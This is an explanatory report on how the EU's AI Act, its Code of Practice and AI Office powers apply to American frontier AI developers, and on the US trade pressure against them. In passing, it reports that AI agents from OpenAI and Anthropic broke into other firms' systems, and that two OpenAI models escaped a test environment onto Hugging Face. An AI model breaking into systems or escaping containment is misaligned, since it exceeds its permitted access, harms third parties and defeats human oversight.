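# European demands for checks on American frontier AI companies, and the limits of transatlantic coordination

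## Who makes frontier AI, who regulates it, and what a check can be

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, summarise a contract, discuss a medical scan and, increasingly, carry out long tasks without supervision. Only a handful of companies can afford to build one, and most of them are American: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by Google; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. Europe has smaller developers, including Mistral in Paris, which builds general-purpose language models, and Black Forest Labs in Freiburg, Germany, which makes models that generate images.

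Many of the people and firms that use the American models are European, and their governments want a say in how safe those models are. In 2025 and 2026 they pressed for audits, compulsory tests, accident reports and the power to take a model off the market. The companies and the US government accepted some of these demands and fought others.

### Why a European regulator can reach an American company

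European regulators have authority over what an American company sells in Europe, though not over its laboratory in San Francisco. The European Union has long regulated foreign makers of cars, chemicals and software through their European sales, and the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence, works the same way. The Act's enforcement powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

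The hold is limited because a company can keep a model out of Europe or launch it there months late, which puts part of the rule's burden on European customers. It is also unsettled how much of a company's conduct the law covers. In October 2026, lawyers were contesting the Act's reach after AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other firms' systems (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). An unreleased model inside an American laboratory is a difficult case because nobody in Europe has bought it yet.

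### The checks, from weakest to strongest

The weakest check is a safety policy that a company publishes, listing the dangers it tests for and the results that would make it hold a model back. The company writes the policy and also judges whether it has kept to it. If the company declines to publish one, a government with no law requiring it can only complain. Some American states do require publication and can fine companies that don't comply, but the companies still choose much of the content.

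Incident reporting laws take some of that judgement away from the company by defining which events it must report to an authority and fining it if it doesn't. But the authority can only impose a fine if it finds out about the unreported event. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a corporate blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

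An external evaluation, or audit, is an examination of a model or of a company's safety practice by people the company does not employ. Audits vary widely in strength, depending largely on who picks the examiners and who can read their reports. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed an accord under which each company would hire an "independent external auditor" and set up a committee of its own board to read the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but a company that ignores it breaks no law. Under a statutory audit, by contrast, the authority can choose the examiners itself and fine a company that shuts them out.

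Mandatory pre-release testing requires a developer to have a model tested for dangerous capabilities before launch, and launching an untested model is an offence. The law may still leave the decision to launch with the developer once the test is done. Under licensing, the developer may not release a model until a public authority gives permission.

Politicians often blur testing rules and licensing rules. In a hypothetical case, a Californian developer plans to launch a model called Heron in Europe on 1 March. In February, government testers find that Heron gives a beginner real help in breaking into hospital computers. Under a testing rule, the developer receives their report, adds safeguards, decides that the remaining risk is tolerable, and legally launches on 1 March. Under a licensing rule, the testers deliver the same report, but the developer cannot launch Heron until an official approves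 it.

Suppose instead that the testers find nothing wrong, but the authority is short of staff and has not replied by the end of February. Heron launches on time if it only has to pass a test, but if it needs a licence, it has to wait, perhaps until the summer.

People who favour licensing regard that wait as the purpose of the rule, because some harms are irreversible and a product should be held back while its safety is in doubt. Opponents answer that an agency with few engineers will delay safe models along with dangerous ones, and that delay also does harm, for example to a hospital that could have used Heron to find and repair its weak points. The disagreement predates AI and can be seen in how cars are regulated. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the government crash-tests some of the vehicles and publishes the results. In the EU, a public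 authority must approve a new type of car before anyone can sell it.

The last check is an authority's power to order a model withdrawn after release, with fines for a company that keeps selling it. It is arguable whether this is stronger than licensing. The authority has to find a fault and act on it, whereas a licensing body need only refuse approval, but withdrawal affects a product that customers have already built their work around. Withdrawal also depends on the developer running the model on its own servers. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anybody may hold a copy, and an order to the developer does not remove those copies.

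### The institutions

The European Commission is the EU's executive, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them directly. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, while national authorities handle most other AI systems. On 2 August 2026 the Office gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). RANE's *Brussels to gain enforcement powers over most capable AI models* (2026), citing Politico, also lists withdrawal from the EU market. These powers do not include licensing. A fine of 3 percent of turnover is a serious threat to any company, but the Office needs staff to build a case. Its evaluation unit had 36 when the powers began, according to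 Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

The US federal government has no general statute on frontier models. Presidents have instead used executive orders, which are instructions to federal agencies that a successor can cancel. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of very large models to notify the government before training and to share their safety test results. Trump rescinded that order when he returned to office. On 2 June 2026 he signed a new order under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to chosen partners. The order covers models with advanced cyber capabilities, and the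 director of the National Security Agency decides which ones qualify, as Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* explains. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the relevant section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. Even so, the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, considers the order the most far-reaching federal move into the AI market so far, because Biden's order sought test results but not access to the models.

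CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does most of the federal testing. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. (In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence; "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.) CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that CAISI can test the models' underlying capabilities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This is deeper access than many regulators get, but companies face no penalty for refusing it.

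CAISI is also supposed to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. European officials who hope to share testing with CAISI are therefore approaching an agency instructed to resist some of their rules.

The centre is also weak at present. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had a budget of $10 million a year, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its safety reports. NIST still lists new work, however, including a draft guide open for comment until February 2027. In October the White House was planning to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that politics will influence the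 centre's findings, while others expect closeness to the president to bring it more money.

The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020 and has no part in the AI Office. Its counterpart to CAISI is the AI Security Institute, which the government launched in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. The institute began as a testing and research body with no power to demand a model, fine a developer or stop a release, so it relied on what companies agreed to hand over. It lacks the legal powers that the EU has, but its budget is about eight times CAISI's, according to ABC News's figures.

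The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies (the US, Canada, Japan, the UK, France, Germany and Italy) in which the EU also takes part. It doesn't make laws. Its leaders meet once a year and issue statements, under a rotating presidency that France held in 2026 and the US takes over in 2027. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, calculated that members had kept their promises on AI at an average rate of 92 percent, compared with 78 percent for G7 promises in general. But the AI average rests on four assessments, and one perfect score went to a vague pledge to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI". The leaders' commitments have also shifted away from AI's risks, which were the subject of 21 of their 24 commitments on AI in 2018 but only eight of the 47 in their 2025 statement on AI.

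### Voluntary coordination before 2025

Before the present disputes, governments on both sides of the Atlantic had tried to coordinate by consent. The first text, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, was issued on 30 October 2023. It contains eleven actions, including internal and independent external testing before launch, public reports on significant new models, and sharing information about incidents. The code is "voluntary guidance", and most of its sentences use the word "should". The G7 also let each jurisdiction implement the actions in its own way, so the EU could write them into statute and the US could leave them to the companies, and both would be following the code. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, saw a promising signal of international alignment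 in the wider package, which ministers endorsed that December. The governments had agreed on a shared vocabulary. The G7 had also promised monitoring tools, and in February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a voluntary questionnaire in which companies describe their own practice.

Three days after the Hiroshima code appeared, the UK closed the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, with a statement on testing. Ten countries, the EU and ten companies joined the statement, and the companies included all the large American developers and Mistral. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that until then only the companies had tested new models, and that nobody should rely on them to "mark their own homework". The statement was more cautious. Governments would "plan" to build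 testing capacity and to work towards shared standards, with no deadline and no penalty.

Under the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), each government was to ensure that outsiders evaluated the models "developed within their countries" and to share the results, where it could do so safely, with countries where the models would be used. For frontier models, this put Washington in charge of nearly all the evaluations and left most European governments waiting for results, although they were still responsible for protecting their own citizens.

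Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the British institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The British and American institutes later jointly tested a model before its release, so the promise had some effect, but the companies decided when to keep it.

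At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made firmer promises, set out in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024). Each would publish a safety framework before the following summit in Paris, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. The task was specific and had a deadline, and by the Paris summit in February 2025 the large American developers had all published frameworks, though xAI's was a draft. Outsiders could now compare what a company did with what it had written. But each company still set its own thresholds and could change its approach if it publicly explained why. Information too sensitive to publish would go to "trusted actors", including the government of the country where the company was based, which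 again favoured Washington.

Governments tried to set the thresholds themselves instead of leaving them to the companies. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that on the second day at Seoul, 27 countries, including the US, and the EU committed to agree on common thresholds. The main text offered in Paris nine months later was a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The EU and more than sixty countries accepted it, but the US and the UK refused.

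## The checks the European Union has written into law

The AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU (a "provider") to document the model and publish a summary of what went into its training. Providers of models with systemic risk, the legal category for the most capable ones, must also test for dangers and reduce them, report serious accidents and keep the models secure. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The delay gave providers time to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

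The Act defines systemic risk, in summary, as one that arises from the unusual capabilities of the strongest general-purpose models, could seriously affect the EU market or public safety, and could spread through the many products built on one model. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (30 July 2026) gives as examples disasters involving chemical, biological or nuclear material, cyberattacks, manipulation of the public, violations of fundamental rights and AI that escapes human control.

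### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act uses the amount of arithmetic done in training a model as a first estimate of how capable the model will be. *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, places a model in the stricter group if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that it does once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).

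A developer can estimate the figure from two numbers: the model's parameters, which are the adjustable values it consists of, and its training tokens, which are the word fragments it learns from. Each time a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

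training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If Heron, the imaginary Californian model due to launch in Europe, has 400 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the threshold. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same text would take 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

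The Commission's guidelines for providers give the same result. In one example, reported by PPC Land, the Commission calculated 7.5 × 10^22 operations for a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The annex to the guidelines (European Commission, 2025) also has a method based on the type of chip and the hours it ran. A second example has only one billion parameters, but its developer used 370,000 hours of chip time, for a total of 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The smaller model took almost nine times as much computing as the larger one, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to the total.

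The guidelines also use a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, as a sign that a model counts as general-purpose. A model trained for one narrow task can fall outside the rules even above that threshold. The AI governance expert Luiza Jarovsky thought many readers had missed this.

Compute is a crude measure of danger. Training methods improve, so developers can get more ability from the same amount of compute each year, and a small model that learns from a larger one's answers can acquire much of its skill with little compute. But developers know the figure early and can hardly dispute it. The recital (explanatory paragraph) behind the rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, notes that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate compute in advance. They can therefore tell that a model will cross the threshold before it does. Tests of dangerous capabilities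 can't give this early warning because they can't be run until the model exists.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the models above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risk. The Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, though as of 27 July 2026 it was still 10^25.

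Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. If Heron's developer booked its chips in June and did the sum above the same week, the Commission would learn of Heron about eight months before the launch. The developer does not have to wait for a reply, and the Commission cannot use the notification to stop the training or the launch. If the developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model once it finds out about Heron.

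### What the law asks of a provider

*Article 53* applies to every general-purpose model. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model and what the results were, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. It must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. A company that sells hospitals software built on Heron, for example, would be entitled to know where Heron tends to fail. The provider also needs a policy for obeying EU copyright law, including a way to recognise authors and publishers who have reserved their rights. Finally, it must fill in a template from the AI Office summarising its training material, and this summary is the only item the article requires it to make public.

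Article 54, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces, also requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before offering the model there. The representative keeps the documentation available and deals with the AI Office, so an official in Brussels with a question for a laboratory in California has someone in the EU who must answer.

Developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. A frontier company therefore can't avoid these duties by releasing its model's weights openly.

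Article 55 sets out the duties specific to frontier models. The provider must evaluate the model with tools that reflect "the state of the art", and the evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", for which the Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines. Finally, it must protect the model and the machines that run it against attack, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards the company applies on its own servers.

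Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough, who should perform them or how much risk is too much. It is also unclear when the duties begin. The article covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before they reach the market. If an unreleased model broke out of a test, the AI Office and the company could therefore both cite the law to support opposing views on whether the duties applied.

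### The safety chapter of the Code of Practice

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code of Practice to make these duties concrete, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the one on safety and security applies only to the few that make models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the code the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might shape expectations elsewhere.

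The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) relies on two documents. One is the framework, in which a company describes how it handles serious risks across all its models. Every signatory has to examine four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. METR (2025), an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, published a sample framework that follows the Code. The sample covers how the company finds and analyses risks, how it decides whether they are acceptable, when it expects its models to reach higher tiers of risk, what safeguards it will then apply, and who inside the company is responsible for this work.

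The tiers matter most, because they commit a company to safeguards before it knows its test results. Heron's developer might define three tiers for cyber offence. At the first, the model only explains well-known attacks. At the second, it gives a beginner real help in breaking into a hospital's computers. At the third, it finds and exploits unknown flaws without assistance. The developer would write down the safeguards that each tier requires. When the February tests put Heron in the second tier, the developer, its staff and the AI Office can all look up which safeguards the developer committed to.

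The other document is the model report, which covers a single model. It contains the test results, the safeguards and the company's reasons for believing that the remaining risk is acceptable. A company that signs the Code promises not to go ahead if the risk is unacceptable by its own criteria. The report must reach the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 working days later if the company has submitted an interim report and the Office accepts that it is acting in good faith. The developer can therefore file Heron's report on the morning of 1 March and launch the model that afternoon, before the Office has read the report.

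The company must bring in qualified outside evaluators as well as run its own tests, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which summarises the relevant appendices. It may do without outside evaluators only if its model is comparably safe to one that has already proved safe, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed.

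The first exception will cover few true frontier models. To count as similarly safe, a model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, and companies rarely launch a flagship that is no better than its predecessor. The exception will mostly help with smaller and cheaper versions. The second exception is more worrying because few organisations can test a frontier model well, and each has limited capacity. When several companies launch in the same month, some may truthfully report that they could not find an evaluator. The Code does at least require such a company to treat the missing evaluation as an added source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

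Evaluators who are given access are supposed to see a great deal, including, according to the Future of Life Institute, the model's internal signals, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. In practice, companies have often given outside testers much less. A tester who sees only the finished product learns mainly whether its safeguards work at the time of the test, while one who has the version with the fewest safeguards can find out what the model would do for someone who got around them.

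The first draft was more demanding. The Decoder reported that it would have committed signatories to ensuring "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and that it named the AI Office as a possible tester. Had that provision survived, officials would routinely have had access to models before launch. Under the final version, the AI Office reads the report from evaluators whom the companies look for themselves.

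### Who signed, and why Meta refused

About 26 companies initially signed the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories. The large American companies among them are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. The safety chapter doesn't affect most of the smaller firms because they make no models it covers. No Chinese developer is on the list.

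xAI signed only the safety chapter. In a statement reported by The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, it declared its support for AI safety, but it objected to other parts of the Act and the Code as harmful to innovation and called the copyright rules an overreach. This is an unusual place to draw the line. The chapter xAI accepted is the one about catastrophic risks, which asks the most of a frontier developer, and the chapters it rejected are the ones that every small provider has to deal with. xAI still owes the EU a copyright policy and a training summary, and must show in some other way that they are adequate.

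Meta did not sign any of the Code. TechInformed reported that the company found it too restrictive and thought it set Europe "down the wrong path". In July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the Code left developers with legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act, and would hold back both frontier AI in Europe and the European companies hoping to build on it.

The complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some merit. Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators, but the Code requires them unless an exception applies. A company that signs the Code therefore accepts a duty that a court might not have found in the Act, and owes it to the authority that can fine the company. Signing also doesn't provide full legal protection. The Act lets a provider rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a formal European standard exists, but only such a standard creates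 a legal presumption of compliance.

In the Code's defence, Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation, and by 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all using outside evaluators before launching their models. "State of the art" should arguably mean at least what Meta's main competitors already did. Meta refused to sign, but the Commission replied that the Act is mandatory even though the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories enjoy "increased trust", while other companies have to demonstrate compliance by other means. Lawfare adds that, under the guidelines, companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information and will have to provide more detail. The Commission also considers commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

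Meta therefore has to persuade the AI Office with its own method, and the Office has to judge a method that nobody else uses, which takes both sides time. But if the Office never assesses it, Meta will have kept its freedom and given up little in return, and the companies that signed will notice.

### The powers in force since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, gained four powers over providers. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed other parts of the Act but did not change this date.

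The AI Office will normally begin with a request for information under Article 91. It can demand the documents a provider has to keep and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The Office must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of the request, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write. The Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

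If the answers don't show whether the company is complying, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work and may request access to the model, including its source code, through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or other technical means.

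Article 92 does not establish a pre-release evaluation stage, although The Next Web reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not expressly limit evaluations to models already on sale, but both grounds for an evaluation involve doubt about a particular provider or risk. A company could also make a good argument for refusing a pre-release evaluation, because the Act excludes research models that are not yet on the market.

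When the Office finds a problem, Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54. The Commission can also request safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, and it can request that the provider restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined.

The wording is uneven. The provision on requesting compliance mentions Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission would apparently need to carry out an evaluation before demanding better safeguards from Heron's developer. Yet the text requires no evaluation for withdrawal, a far more drastic step, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court seems very unlikely to let the Commission take a widely used model off the market on less evidence than it needs to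 ask for better safeguards. Until a case reaches court, the cautious course for the AI Office is to evaluate a model before taking either step.

Many cases will probably end before the Office requests measures. It can first open a "structured dialogue" with the company, and if a provider of a model with systemic risk then offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the case. Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, where companies regularly settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour. A settlement can come within weeks, while a contested decision may take years. However, the quality of a settlement depends on how well the Office knows what to ask for.

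*Article 101* caps fines at 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is the higher limit for companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15 percent of its turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and Lawfare puts the maximum for Google's parent, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion.

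The same cap applies to breaking the rules, withholding or falsifying information, refusing access for an evaluation and ignoring a requested measure. (Lawfare describes a lower limit of 1 percent or €7.5 million for withheld information and refused access, but Article 101 has no such tier.) A company therefore can't lower its maximum fine by hiding a violation instead of disclosing it. To impose a fine, the Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

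Under Article 111, a provider that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply. This extension has limited effect at the frontier, because companies replace their best models within months, and the leading models of late 2026 all came out after the cut-off. However, the Commission treats a provider's further development of a model as part of that model's lifecycle, so a company might argue that a product it released in 2026 is still an old model if its main training run belongs to a model that was on the market before the cut-off.

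### How much of an audit this is

The AI Act allows the Commission to audit frontier companies but does not require regular audits. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Under the AI Act, a frontier company could in principle go years without being examined by the AI Office, if the office had no questions about its paperwork and the scientific panel issued no alert.

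The Code partly fills this gap, because signatories have outsiders evaluate each new frontier model unless an exception applies. But the company chooses these outsiders itself, and they examine only one model, while a fuller audit would also cover whether the company follows its own framework from month to month. To check that, the AI Office has to rely on documents, questions and employees willing to talk. The most intrusive examination in the system, by experts the Commission chooses and with access to the source code, happens only if the Office decides to start it.

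A provider doesn't need permission at any point in this process, so it isn't licensing either. Heron's developer notifies the Commission when it books its chips, then writes its framework, tests the model, files its report and launches, making each of these decisions itself.

Fear of a recall can lead a company to seek the regulator's approval before launching a model, so critics in industry sometimes describe the power to withdraw models as a licence by another name. They are partly right about a company about to release a model on which millions of customers will depend, which may well send the AI Office a draft report and wait for objections. But the company can stop waiting and launch at any time, and the Commission would then have to build a case that could survive in court to remove the model. By then, harm such as an attack on a hospital may already have happened, and a recall would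 not undo it.

### The people who have to do it

How effective these powers are depends on the staff who use them. The count given earlier was 36 people in the evaluation unit. In the same week as that count, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the AI Office was taking on a further 38 people to monitor AI companies. The two figures are so close that they may describe much the same team. If they don't, the Office has roughly doubled its staff but would still have less than half of the 160 people that Pour Demain recommended for 2030.

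The Future of Life Institute compared the flagship models of eight developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies. A unit of 36 people covering only those eight would have four or five for each. They would have to read the developer's framework and every model report, follow up incidents and, if there were an evaluation, run technical tests that companies assign to whole departments.

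The Commission has tried to bring in outside expertise. Its press release announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the verification and control of AI systems. The panel also has a legal role, since its alerts can trigger an evaluation. But by the end of July 2026 it had only recently held its first meeting, a year after the duties it helps to police took effect.

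The AI Office also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on general-purpose models and suspect the provider of breaking the rules. These channels may help a small regulator more than another dozen inspectors would, because an engineer at the company knows which test it skipped, while the AI Office might not learn this from model reports.

With so few people, the Office has to choose which problems to pursue first. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, expected it to begin with those common to all providers, such as safety and security. Its workload is also growing, because the July 2026 amendments put it in charge of many AI products that companies build on their own models. Lawfare points out that the Commission's team for online platforms started with a larger staff and years of experience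 in competition cases, yet imposed no fines in the first year of its early proceedings.

Money alone won't solve the shortage. According to Lawfare, independent evaluators who can assess a frontier model are even scarcer than the Office's own staff. The Code also leads the companies to seek out these evaluators, and one who has just helped OpenAI or Google with a model report is an awkward choice to check that report for the Commission.

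## American trade pressure and Europe's delays

Six months before the AI Act's first duties for general-purpose models took effect, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that Europe was heading the wrong way. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He warned that excessive regulation could kill a young industry and criticised the EU's rules on online content and data protection. He also distrusted large companies that asked for safety rules, because such rules might protect them from smaller rivals.

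*Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) described Vance's speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. R Street welcomed it in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a defence of "permissionless innovation", the view that developers should launch first and governments should deal with harms as they appear.

The US and the UK then did not sign the summit's declaration (Associated Press, 2025), but their reasons differed. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security, which is hardly an objection to regulation.

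The US government soon objected to the frontier rules themselves. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission opposing the Code of Practice, then still in draft. The Commission still went ahead and published the Code in July.

### The joint statement of August 2025

Tariffs gave the Americans more bargaining power than speeches did. Trump and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reached an outline trade deal in Scotland in July 2025, and the two sides published the details on 21 August. Under the Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), the US would cap its tariff on most European goods at 15 percent. The EU would drop its tariffs on American industrial goods and intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

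The two sides committed to "address unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for the traffic they cause. Both sides also ruled out customs duties on electronic transmissions.

The statement does not mention the AI Act or the two laws American officials object to most, the Digital Markets Act (competition rules for the largest online platforms) and the Digital Services Act (rules on illegal content and other risks on platforms). According to PYMNTS, the Americans had pressed for changes to the Digital Services Act during the negotiations.

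The statement names two other European laws, which make large companies answer for environmental and social harm in their supply chains. The EU promised that these laws would not unduly restrict transatlantic trade, and a year later the US cited that pledge when it urged the EU to ease them, according to CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026). American negotiators have no comparable pledge to cite against the AI Act, only the word "unjustified", which the statement does not define. The framework is also not legally binding, according to GMF's *Trade Explainer* (2025).

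Within days Trump threatened new tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries with digital taxes or digital regulation. "Appeasement has barely lasted a week," Tobias Gehrke of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Euronews (2025).

### How a Section 301 action works

Many of the threats since then have invoked Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It allows the US Trade Representative (USTR), currently Jamieson Greer, to retaliate against a foreign government's policy if it is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens or restricts American commerce. A policy can be "unreasonable" without breaking any treaty. But if a trade agreement covers the matter, USTR may not act unilaterally, according to White & Case's *US Trade Representative Initiates Section 301 Investigation of France's Digital Services Tax*.

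USTR can open a case on its own initiative or after a petition. It publishes a notice and asks the foreign government for consultations. It collects written comments and usually holds a hearing. It then decides, normally within a year, whether the policy meets the legal test, and chooses a penalty.

Retaliation under Section 301 can hit European exporters with no direct connection to technology. A case about search engines, for example, can lead to a tariff on cheese. Yan Guangpu, a trade consultant quoted by Feng (2026) in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, considers this the tool's most damaging feature.

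In 2019 France introduced a 3 percent tax on the revenue of large digital companies. USTR opened a case that July, found the tax discriminatory in December, and in July 2020 announced tariffs of 25 percent on French goods worth $1.3 billion. It suspended the tariffs before collecting anything, and France kept its tax. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Trade Representative* reports that France more recently moved towards doubling the rate to 6 percent and then put the increase on hold, and that Greer mentioned this while warning that he had "tools at our disposal". The threat of tariffs may have helped to stop the increase.

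Section 301 tariffs can also last for years. The US first imposed them on Chinese goods in 2018, and in August 2026 they still ran from 7.5 to 100 percent, according to Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026).

### Threats, visa bans and new tariffs

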